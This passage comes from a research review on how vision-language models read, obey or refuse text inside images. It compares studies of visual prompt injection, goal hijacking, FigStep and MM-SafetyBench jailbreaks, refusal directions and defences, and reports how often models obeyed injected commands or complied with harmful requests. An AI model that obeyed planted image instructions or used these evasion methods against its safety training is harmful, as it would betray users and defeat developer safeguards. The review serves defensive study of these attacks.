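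Other methods place reading at different depths. In Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, Shalankin could identify the written number from the activations with 98.5% accuracy at layer 7 and 100% at layer 14, before the bottleneck begins in the version that Steinberg and Gal studied. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that swapped image tokens between paired pictures, one layer at a time, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The swap affected reading most at layer 22, where it changed 92.8% of answers, and counting most at layer 12. These results can be reconciled because a classifier can detect the text as soon as it is present, whereas removing or swapping it has the most effect around the point where the model uses it.

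### What else goes when reading goes

To see what the removal does to other abilities, Steinberg and Gal tested counting, spatial reasoning and general questions about photographs. None of these should require much reading:

| Model | Layers changed | Counting | Spatial reasoning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
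| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

The results are best for Qwen3-VL-4B. The change lowered its reading accuracy by 56 points, did little other harm, and improved its counting. Removing three components from layers 16–20 raised counting scores by as much as 6.9 points. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text competes with other visual information for space in the residual stream. But they tried 14 combinations of layers and components on this model, and picking the best of many attempts tends to overstate how well a method works. Two of the paper's tables also give different values for some of the counting results. With three components removed from layers 17–20, the counting score rises by 2.1 points in one table and falls by 3.5 in the other.

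The removal doesn't have fewer side effects in a larger model, either. The same change that slightly helped the 4B model lowered the 8B model's score on general questions by 14 points.

In InternVL, removing a single component at layer 2 did broad damage, and spatial accuracy fell to 25%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that reading and general vision are tightly bound in this model, but one of their controls suggests otherwise. Removing five components from layers 19–22 cut reading by 73.2 points, almost as much as at layer 2, while counting fell by only 0.5 points and spatial reasoning by 3.7, and performance on general questions improved by a point. Reading may be bound to the rest of vision only in InternVL's earliest layers. If so, the layer where an intervention hurts reading most is the wrong place to target reading alone.

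### From copying the words to following them

In the Qwen models at least, the attention heads that copy typed words probably also help carry words from an image to the output. If so, an instruction printed in an image would need no separate mechanism to enter the agent's plan, since the model can already put it into words. The InternVL2 results make it less certain how far this applies to other model families.

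The experiments on heads and text directions score only transcripts and answers to the user's own questions, so none of them tests whether a model obeys an instruction it reads, such as "open this link." A shopping agent can click on the banner's link without writing out the banner's text, and the OCR heads might play a different part in that choice or none. Steinberg and Gal suggest that their directions could help detect or block visual prompt injection, but they measured only reading and the side effects.

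A model with shared copying heads can still keep track of where words came from. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 models a photograph with a caption that didn't match it, then asked what was in one or the other. The best models almost always answered from the correct source. A linear probe on three of the models separated image tokens from typed tokens perfectly at the language model's input. So a model has the information that the banner is part of a picture, at least at the input, and could in principle use it to give the banner's words less authority.

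Shalankin's experiment comes closest to testing whether models obey text in an image. Models rated the visual appeal of street photographs with a line such as "Rate this image as 8/10" written on them. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered without reasoning first, it returned exactly the written number whenever that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Gemma-4-E4B mostly rated the photograph itself. The written number explained only 18% of the variation in its ratings, although a classifier could recover the number from the model's activations with 99.98% accuracy.

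## When text in an image is obeyed as well as read

Gemma-4-E4B mostly ignored the ratings written on Shalankin's photographs, although its activations contained them. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a model failed to read the attacker's words. Image encoders keep getting better at reading, so any protection that depends on misreading is unlikely to last.

### Goal hijacking

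In goal hijacking, an attacker makes a model drop its user's task and do another one. Perez and Ribeiro described this in 2022 for typed text, where the new task was to print a set phrase. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues extended it to images and to many kinds of task in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024). For each of 500 pictures, they drew two tasks at random from a list of ordinary tasks about that picture. The user typed one, and the other appeared in a white margin above the picture with an order to do it instead. An attack succeeded only if the model did only the attacker's task and got it right.

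GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input, switched to the attacker's task in 17.0% of cases and did it correctly in 92.94% of those, for a success rate of 15.8%. The success rate was 6.6% for Google's Gemini and below 2% for three open models. The models switched more often when the researchers typed the attacker's text instead of putting it in the image.

Across the five models, attack success correlated with accuracy on a text-reading test at 0.861, and Kimura and colleagues suggest that poor reading protected the weaker models. That is plausible, but five models is a small sample, and the ones that read best were also better at following instructions in general. Reading accuracy doesn't explain why GPT-4V, which recognised the printed instructions well, obeyed typed ones more often. A line in the system prompt telling GPT-4V to ignore instructions in images also cut the success rate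 to 1.8%, without making the words harder to read.

### The same question for newer models

*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, in which the image doesn't tell the model to ignore the user. The user asks for a transcription of an image that contains a short task. When the task was to classify a restaurant review, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both replied that the review was negative instead of transcribing the text. So a printed task alone can divert a model from the user's request.

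The published scores mix these items with ordinary instruction-following questions, so they don't give a hijacking rate. Including the hijacking items lowered MiMo-VL-7B-RL's overall score from 71.4% to 64.7%, hardly changed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's, and raised MiniCPM-V 4.5's. After training on examples that included hijacking, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed the review correctly. Its overall score rose from 78.7% to 89.3%, but training without the hijacking examples raised it almost as much, to 88.4%.

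*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests typed instructions against instructions in images more directly. Six models were given two incompatible instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, with one typed and the other in an image. The models nearly always followed a single instruction in either form. Given both, they were between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as likely to follow the typed one. The models weren't told to distrust the image, so this measures a preference between channels rather than resistance to an outsider's instructions.

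Zhang and colleagues also tested injections by a third party, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and email with software tools. The tools normally return text, some of which an attacker controls. The researchers compared this with rendering everything the tools returned as images. They first tried seven fixed attack templates. Then, on the banking tasks only, they pooled all the attacks found by two automated methods and seven human experts, and counted a case as a success if any of them worked:

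| Model | Fixed attacks, typed | Fixed attacks, rendered | Pooled attacks, typed | Pooled attacks, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

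Rendering never made an attack more successful in these tests, but how much it helped varied widely between models. Against the pooled attacks, it helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a great deal and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite almost not at all. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with a test of 42 cases. If that was the test size, each model's typed and rendered results differ by a single case. Both models already resist most typed attacks, so there are fewer for rendering to prevent.

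### Embedding distance as a predictor

If models are less likely to obey text in an image because they represent it differently from typed text, attacks should work better when the two representations are closer. *Reading Between the Pixels*, by three researchers at Cisco, reports such a pattern for harmful requests. The researchers gave four models 1,000 adversarial prompts from a public safety benchmark, both as typed text and as images of black text on a white background, rendered at twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. GPT-4o counted a response as a successful attack if it contained any information useful for the harmful purpose, even with warnings.

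| Model | Rendered, 6 pixels | Rendered, most successful size | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0% | 75.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

Attack success rose steeply with font size up to about 10 pixels and changed little after that. Even at the font size where GPT-4o was most vulnerable, it complied with typed requests almost five times as often as with requests rendered in images, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B showed almost no difference.

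To measure how close a rendered prompt is to its typed version, the researchers used embedding models, which turn a picture or a text into a single vector. The distance between a prompt p and its image I is

d(p, I) = ‖ v(I)/‖v(I)‖ − t(p)/‖t(p)‖ ‖

where v(I) is the image's vector and t(p) is the text's. Dividing each vector by its length makes both lengths 1, so the distance depends only on the angle between them:

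cos θ = 1 − d²/2

With the embedding model JinaCLIP, the average distance between the image and the typed prompt fell from 1.265 to 1.090 as the font size grew from 6 to 28 pixels, so the cosine rose from about 0.20 to about 0.41. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the distance fell from 0.976 at 6 pixels to 0.739 at 26 pixels, and the cosine rose from about 0.52 to 0.73. Across the twelve font sizes, the attack worked more often when the image was closer to the typed prompt. The correlation between distance and attack success was −0.71 to −0.80 for JinaCLIP, depending on the target model, and −0.81 to −0.93 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

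These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem that rendered words influence a model because it represents them like typed ones. Each correlation rests on only twelve averages, and the two smallest fonts have a large influence. Leaving out the 6- and 8-pixel averages changes the JinaCLIP correlations to +0.21 for GPT-4o, +0.80 for Claude, −0.13 for Mistral and −0.57 for Qwen3-VL. Very small text is hard for both the embedding model and the target to read, so legibility alone could produce most of the original pattern. The embedding models are also separate from the target models, so the distance doesn't measure what happens inside GPT-4o or Claude.

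The researchers next altered the 20-pixel images in nine ways, including blur, noise and rotation. With the unaltered images, this made ten conditions, and the correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.99. Heavy blur increased the JinaCLIP distance from 1.110 to 1.244 and lowered success on Claude from 18.0% to 0.7%, which also fits the legibility explanation. However, noise produced the shortest distance, 1.078, but success was slightly lower than for unaltered images on all four models.

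In the paper's table, a 30-degree rotation cuts attack success against Claude from 18.0% to 8.3%, although the paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation. That is a slightly larger relative fall than Mistral's, from 74.5% to 37.7%. Small differences in these tables mean little, because Qwen3-VL-4B scored 48.2% on unaltered 20-pixel images in one experiment and 43.4% in the other.

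Comparing different kinds of prompt at the same font size makes legibility less of a problem, and the link between shorter distance and success mostly disappears. Prompts from an automated method called GPTFuzz had the shortest average distance between their image and typed versions, 1.07, but never succeeded against GPT-4o as images. Those from another method, TAP, had an average distance of 1.12 and succeeded 38.4% of the time.

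In all these tests, the user told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so the results can't show whether a model would obey printed words the user never mentioned.

### Bringing the image closer to the text

The same group at Cisco then changed the distance directly in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, altering degraded images of harmful prompts so that embedding models would place them closer to the typed versions. For each kind of degradation, they chose 50 prompts that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but had failed on both as degraded images.

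After the change, between 2% and 16% of the attacks worked on GPT-4o and between 2% and 28% on Claude, depending on the degradation. Both models started at 0% because the researchers had selected only attacks that had failed, and retrying the same images unchanged might also have produced some successes. The researchers didn't compare the result with an equally large change that did not alter the distance.

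Making the text easier to read mostly led GPT-4o to refuse more often. With 6-pixel text, it couldn't read 35 of the 50 images before the change and refused 10. Afterwards it couldn't read 10 and refused 28, and only one attack worked. With heavily blurred text, Claude returned 14 empty responses instead of 39, and the attack success rate rose by 28 points. Mistral, which was already easy to attack, became harder to attack in three of the five conditions.

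So a shorter embedding distance can help a model read the text in an image, but it doesn't have a fixed effect on compliance. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful requests succeed most often at intermediate legibility and less often when the text is clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 42.9% of the requests at the image quality that produced the most compliance, and with none when they were typed. The Cisco experiments found the opposite order, but the two groups used different prompts and judges.

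### Understanding rendered text

A model can transcribe a question correctly from an image and still answer it less accurately than if it were typed. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VISTA-Bench* with 1,500 questions about pictures and general knowledge, each presented both as typed text and as an image of that text. GPT-5.2 scored 69.5% on the typed questions and 57.8% on the rendered ones, a drop of 11.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped by only 1.6 points, from 81.9% to 80.3%, and MiMo-VL-7B-RL by 0.3. Many other open models lost between 5 and 15 points.

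To find out how much of this gap came from misreading, the researchers used separate OCR programs to convert the rendered questions back to text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.0% on the best program's output, compared with 52.3% on the rendered questions and 59.1% on the original typed ones. The researchers take the remaining 3.1 points as a sign that the gap involves more than recognition. But the model was given text rather than images in this test, so OCR errors are a simpler explanation.

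*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for that conclusion because it uses the model's own transcripts. On a set of school mathematics problems, InternVL3-8B answered 42.5% correctly from images. When it first transcribed each image and then received its transcript as typed text, it answered 87.9% correctly, so it had evidently read most of the problems well enough to solve them. Sun and colleagues found that image input made responses 5 to 19 times shorter and left out much of the step-by-step working, which they consider the main cause of the gap. Across models and tasks, transcription errors correlated with accuracy on images at only 0.238.

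These gaps also depend on how the text looks. Changing only the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points. On questions about scientific papers, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.8% from images of the original pages and 53.3% from typed text. Tests with black text on a plain background may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles a real web page. A model that reasons less about printed text might miss an instruction or follow it without questioning it, so the effect of less reasoning on injection is unclear.

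### Measuring reading and obeying separately

Comprehension and obedience need separate tests on the same material. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted commands in documents that models used to answer questions. The commands told the model to append a marker to its answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. The system prompt told the model not to trust the documents. For 90 documents, the researchers tested whether three models could transcribe the command, whether they could identify what it asked for, and whether they carried it out when answering the user's question:

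| Model and command | Typed: carried out | Image: transcribed | Image: identified | Image: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 73.2% | 66.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 68.9% | 72.0% | 24.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 96.7% | 75.6% | 48.9% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 82.2% | 51.8% | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 64.4% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 0.0% |
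| GPT-5-nano, replace | 30.0% | 36.6% | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 97.8% | 97.8% | 93.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 26.7% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Gemini could transcribe and explain almost every command in the images, but it carried out only some of them and never replaced its answer when told to, so poor reading can't explain why it didn't obey. Obedience also depends on the command's content. Qwen ignored nearly all the commands to append or format, but replaced its answer more than three-quarters of the time when told to. A low average attack success rate could hide a weakness like this.

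The reading tests are also flawed, because the model has to follow the researchers' request to pass. Liu and colleagues showed Qwen typed commands to replace its answer and asked it to transcribe them, but it obeyed 89 of the 90 commands instead. It scored close to zero for transcription, even though it had clearly read them.

The gap also remains when the model understands the documents equally well as text and as images. Qwen answered the question perfectly in both formats for 46 documents. On those, it obeyed commands to append a marker 72.39% of the time when they appeared in text and 3.37% of the time when they appeared in images.

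The researchers then replaced the page images with OCR transcripts, errors included. Qwen carried out 41.80% of the commands to append and format when they appeared in the transcripts, compared with 1.11% in the images and 70.96% in the original text. A system that transcribes screenshots before passing them to a model could therefore make an injection more likely to work, at least with a model like Qwen.

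Changing the user's message also had a large effect. The page stayed the same, but the user either prohibited or permitted whatever operation the document requested, without naming it. With permission, Gemini carried out every command to append or format, whether typed or printed, but it obeyed few of the printed ones when the user prohibited them. Permission also greatly increased Qwen's obedience to printed commands. Even with permission, GPT-5-nano obeyed printed commands much less often than typed ones. So some models can carry out printed commands, and fail to do so mainly because the user hasn't authorised them.

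This protection is fragile. When an attacker could try up to eight prepared versions of a command, the difference between typed and printed commands to append shrank from 37 points to 3 for Qwen. The difference nearly vanished for Gemini on commands to append or format, but remained for GPT-5-nano.

### How typed text gets its authority

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. Most examples at this stage are typed, and the model is usually asked to describe images or answer questions about them. In Qwen3.5-9B, instruction tuning raised the success rate of typed injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised the rate for injections rendered as images only from 0.0% to 4.8%.

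Their results don't fully support their further claim that the gap is largely absent before instruction tuning. The base version of InternVL3.5-38B already obeyed 50.0% of the typed injections and 2.4% of the rendered ones, and tuning changed both figures only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence that training matters. They trained three models to follow harmless instructions rendered as images. Injections in images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training data contained no attacks. Converting typed documents to speech also cut the success rate, from 27.3% to 1.3% on GPT-Audio-Mini, so the gap between typed text and other formats isn't peculiar to image encoders. The researchers warn that training agents to operate screens could narrow this gap in the same way. Their method of rendering text as images offers no protection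 when the attacker's words already arrive in a screenshot.

### Where a printed command is stored

Typed and printed commands also differ in where the model keeps them. Liu and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B by preventing every other position from attending to the tokens of the command itself, in all 36 layers of the language model. The table gives the share of responses that used the exact marker and structure the command asked for:

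| Tokens the model couldn't attend to | Typed, append | Typed, format | Image, append | Image, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 83.3% | 53.1% | 79.2% |
| The command | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| The same number of other tokens | 93.8% | 86.5% | 49.0% | 80.2% |
| The whole page with the command | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Blocking a typed command's tokens completely stopped the command from working, but blocking the image tokens covering a printed command had almost no effect. Patches exchange information inside the image encoder, so the tokens for other parts of the page could already contain a usable copy of the command.

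To check this, the researchers kept the command's tokens blocked and replaced the rest of the page's image tokens with those from a page without the command. The model stopped obeying. When the replacement tokens came from a page whose command contained a different marker, the model produced that marker. The pages were identical outside the command's patches, so the encoder must have carried the marker from those patches into the tokens for the rest of the page.

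If screenshots behave like these document pages, the banner's instruction could also be in the image tokens for the glasses beside it. Hiding the banner's hundred or so tokens from the language model would then leave the instruction in those other tokens. Painting over the banner in the screenshot would remove the words before the encoder could spread them.

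## Jailbreaks delivered through images

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with typed examples. If the meaning of an image reaches the language model, that training might carry over to images, and a model that refuses a typed request would also refuse the same request in a picture. Image-borne jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, test this. The results don't apply directly to visual prompt injections, which may ask for nothing harmful. But researchers know fairly well how to find refusal inside a model, so refusal is a good test of whether a trained behaviour carries over from text to images.

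### FigStep and MM-SafetyBench

*FigStep* (2023) introduced a simple attack that moves the harmful request into an image as printed text and leaves only harmless words in the typed prompt. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) tested how pictures affect a model's response to harmful typed questions. LLaVA-1.5 refused or added a warning when the picture was unrelated to the question, but attacks succeeded far more often when it was related. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), the resulting benchmark has 5,040 image-text pairs in 13 scenarios. Its images contain a generated scene, printed words or both.

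Early open models had little protection. Two versions of LLaVA gave harmful responses to 70–78% of the MM-SafetyBench prompts in tests by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, repeated both attacks on six more recent models, all of which now have successors. They took harmful requests from a public benchmark, made five attempts at each, and counted a success if any attempt produced a usable harmful answer:

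| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench, printed words | MM-SafetyBench, scene | MM-SafetyBench, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 5.7% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 11.9% | 22.2% | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 37.7% | 56.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1% | 33.3% | 48.7% | 44.6% |

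GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resist both attacks fairly well, but the Qwen models don't. Claude Haiku 4.5 is weak only against FigStep. This weakness seems specific to that model rather than general to Claude, because *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that FigStep succeeded only 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the same tests, it succeeded 73% of the time against GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. Within MM-SafetyBench, scenes succeeded more often than printed words against all six models, so the models' ability to read text in images isn't the main weakness there.

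### Printed words, harmful pictures and pixel patterns

An image can contribute to a jailbreak in several ways, and only attacks that use printed words require the model to read text in the image. An attacker can pair a photograph of a weapon with a typed request for instructions to make "this object", which requires the model to recognise the weapon. An attacker can also use gradients to find pixel changes that make a harmful answer more likely, without any words or recognisable objects in the image.

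HADES, another benchmark, combines all three kinds of attack. Against LLaVA-1.5, Jiang and colleagues measured a success rate of 41.7% for generated harmful pictures, 75.3% after adding an optimised pattern, and 80.8% after adding printed text as well. Most of the increase therefore came from the optimised pattern, which the model can't read as text. Studies that pool the three kinds of attack can't show how models respond to printed instructions in particular.

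Refusal training may cover printed requests better than harmful pictures. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with a fixed, neutral typed request to list the steps of the activity in an image. The image contained either a harmful scene or a harmful request in printed words. Every model refused the printed requests more often than the scenes. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89.2% of the printed requests and 57.8% of the scenes. In seven of the ten models, the refusal rate for printed requests was within 5 percentage points of the rate for harmful requests typed directly.

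This is compatible with the high success rates above, because Li and colleagues selected requests that models reliably refuse when typed and didn't try to disguise the printed versions. Their result still shows that refusal of typed requests can carry over to printed ones in ordinary cases.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a language model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To compute this refusal direction, researchers run a set of harmful typed prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model. They record the residual stream at the end of each prompt, just before the model answers, and subtract one average from the other:

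r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The refusal signal of a new activation h is the projection h · r̂. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference r is (4, 3), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average projects to 5.2 and the harmless average to 0.2. A typed request with activation (4, 3) has a signal of 5.0, close to the harmful average. If adding a picture changes the activation to (1, 2), the signal drops to 2.0.

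A difference of means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, which can include their topics as well as the model's decision to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, although those for safety and content policy are relatively similar. Steering along each of them still had much the same effect on refusal and over-refusal.

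Azulay and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Qwen3-VL-32B and measured the cosine between it and the model's activations at every layer. They compared four kinds of prompt, which they describe only briefly. Combined with the attack designs in the rest of their paper, the conditions appear to be these:

| Condition | What the model received | Refusal signal in late layers |
|---|---|---|
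| Harmful text | A typed harmful request | Strongest |
| Harmful image | An image of the harmful object, in what the paper calls a "naive attack" | Moderate |
| Object replaced in the image | The same scene with an everyday object in place of the harmful one, and a typed request with placeholders for the harmful terms | Very low |
| Words replaced in text | Typed sentences with an everyday word in place of the harmful term, and the same request with placeholders | Low |

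Azulay and colleagues conclude that replacing the object shuts down the refusal mechanism. The gap between the first two rows suggests that pictures trigger refusal less strongly than text. But Azulay and colleagues don't report the text prompts that accompanied the harmful images, so the wording could explain part of the gap.

The typed version also produced a low signal after replacement, so the effect isn't specific to images. Hiding the harmful term may be enough to lower the signal, whatever form the prompt takes. The model may also have misunderstood the prompt. In the attack tests, the judges classified 45–63% of Qwen3-VL-32B's responses to the replacement attacks as misunderstandings, and a model has no reason to refuse a request it has misunderstood.

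There is some evidence that a model can recover the hidden meaning. Researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B 20 images of dangerous objects, along with edited versions in which harmless objects replaced the dangerous ones. They converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word. Even after the replacement, words such as "weapon" remained prominent in the later layers and faded only near the output. The model appears to recover the meaning without refusing, but it is a smaller model and was asked only to name the object. Confirming this would require measuring the hidden meaning and the refusal signal in the same model on the same prompts.

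The attack rates also give mixed support to the paper's broader claim that text safety training doesn't generalise to images. A code made of visual symbols succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.9% of cases, compared with 10.7% for a typed code. For the other five models, the two rates differed by at most about 8 percentage points. Riddles that hid the harmful concept worked less often as pictures than as text on all five models with results for both, mostly because the models misunderstood the pictures.

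### Whether images push models away from refusing

According to the activation-shift account, the model still has its refusal mechanism, but adding an image moves its activations into a region where the mechanism responds less. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) calls its version the "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse" hypothesis, in which the image moves the model from a refusal state to a distinct jailbreak state.

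Jiang and colleagues define the shift by comparing a prompt x with a version x̃ in which a precise written description replaces the image. If f gives the activation at the last position, the change in the refusal signal is

Δ = (f(x) − f(x̃)) · r̂

In the two-number example, this is 2.0 − 5.0 = −3.0. (The paper defines the refusal direction with the opposite sign, so its shift would be +3.0.) In practice, a description can leave out important details, and generating one takes time. Dynamic Token Reweighting, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, therefore asks how far the model could move back towards refusal if some image tokens counted for less. It gives each image token a weight between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights α that minimise

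−f(x(α)) · r̂ + λ ‖f(x) − f(x(α))‖

The first term rewards a stronger refusal signal, and the second penalises large changes to the activation. Suppose one set of weights raises the signal from 2.0 to 4.0 and moves the activation by 2.5 units. With λ = 0.1, as in the paper, the total falls from −2.0 to −4.0 + 0.25 = −3.75, so the change is worthwhile. The method takes a few gradient steps to lower this total, then removes the tokens with the lowest weights. It needs only 32 harmful and 32 harmless typed prompts to compute the refusal direction.

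On a harmless request, the weights should stay close to 1. To check this, the researchers compared 100 HADES attacks with 100 ordinary questions from MM-Vet, a test of general ability, and found that the refusal signal could rise much further on the attacks. However, the two sets differ in both requests and images. Testing harmful requests with harmless images would have shown whether the method detects a shift caused by the image or just a harmful request.

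These are the results for LLaVA with a Llama 2 language model:

| Defence | HADES, all three elements | MM-SafetyBench, printed words | Reading score | Maths score | Seconds per harmless query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 72.7% | 33.4 | 29.2 | 3.65 |
| CoCA (adjusts the output scores) | 35.7% | 26.3% | 17.4 | 16.9 | 4.26 |
| AdaShield (adds a defensive prompt) | 17.6% | 4.5% | 30.9 | 18.5 | 5.24 |
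| ShiftDC (captions the image, then corrects the shift) | 16.8% | 5.5% | 31.5 | 23.4 | 10.66 |
| Dynamic Token Reweighting | 15.9% | 3.6% | 30.6 | 23.8 | 4.01 |

Dynamic Token Reweighting had the lowest attack success rates, added only 10% to the response time and did not affect object recognition. Jiang and colleagues describe its effects on reading, maths and knowledge as negligible, but the maths score fell by 5.4 points, and the reading score fell slightly further than with AdaShield or ShiftDC. The adaptive test was also weak, because the researchers switched off the 20% or 50% of image tokens with the highest or lowest weights, which is only a rough stand-in for an attacker designing a new image against the defence.

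The success of a defence doesn't prove the explanation behind it, since a large enough disturbance in any direction might restore refusals. To control for this, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested five models at three layers each, using requests that the models had refused without an image. They measured the average shift caused by adding a harmless image, then subtracted it while the model processed a jailbreak image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised the refusal rate from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 15.9%. The measured shift outperformed the random vector in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

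This is good evidence that the direction of the shift matters. But the refusal rate came from a search for standard refusal phrases at the start of the response. When Yin and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, the refusal rate with an image was 81–95% before they subtracted the shift. Subtracting it raised the rate by an average of 8 points, compared with 41 under the phrase search. The judge was a small model and counted deflections as refusals, so its rates may be too high. Even so, part of the apparent drop in refusals seems to have been a change in wording.

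Harmless and jailbreak images shifted the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak images shifted them further. Yin and colleagues suggest that the direction mostly encodes the presence of an image. That fits poorly with the idea of a distinct jailbreak state, although attacks could still differ in how far they shift the activations.

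The presence of an image can't fully explain these jailbreaks, at least in newer models. In the ten models Li and colleagues tested, adding a harmless photograph to a typed harmful request never lowered the refusal rate by more than 2 percentage points, and in Qwen3-VL-2B it raised the rate from 85.6% to 99.3%. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of harmful requests without an image, 0.0% with a harmless, unrelated image, and 28.4% with an attack image.

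### Too few images in safety training

MM-SafetyBench gives a simpler explanation. Developers connect an image encoder to a language model by training them on data without safety examples, so the model never learns to refuse when a relevant picture accompanies a request. If so, nothing suppresses refusal, and adding safety examples with images should fix the problem.

A result in *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) supports this. The researchers paired each of 700 ordinary photographs with a harmless question and with one that becomes harmful only in combination with the picture. For example, if a user shows a photograph of an open fire and asks for the best place to warm cold hands, a model could cause harm by recommending the flames. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these 1,400 examples raised its share of safe answers on a separate benchmark from 26.3% to 69.5%. LLaVA-1.5-7B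 improved from 13.2% to 73.7%. Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.2% to 7.0%.

A gain this large from 1,400 examples suggests that the models could already understand most of the dangerous combinations and needed to learn how to respond. But the gain doesn't rule out an activation shift, because fine-tuning might work by correcting one.

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a refusal direction from typed prompts, without any harmful images, and used it to steer models that were describing safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, steering increased refusals of unsafe pictures more than refusals of safe ones. But it also caused many mistakes, and at one layer of Gemma 3 the model refused 96.4% of the safe pictures.

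The cause was an offset common to all images. In Gemma 3, activations for safe and unsafe pictures both pointed strongly along the text-derived refusal direction, whatever the pictures showed. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the offset by averaging the activations for images of random plain colours, then subtracted it:

h′ = h − mean(plain-colour images)

After this correction, the model's activations for unsafe pictures moved closer to those for typed requests it refuses, and its activations for safe pictures moved closer to those for typed requests it accepts. The full method, which steers only activations that point towards refusal, raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on video jailbreaks by 59.4 points.

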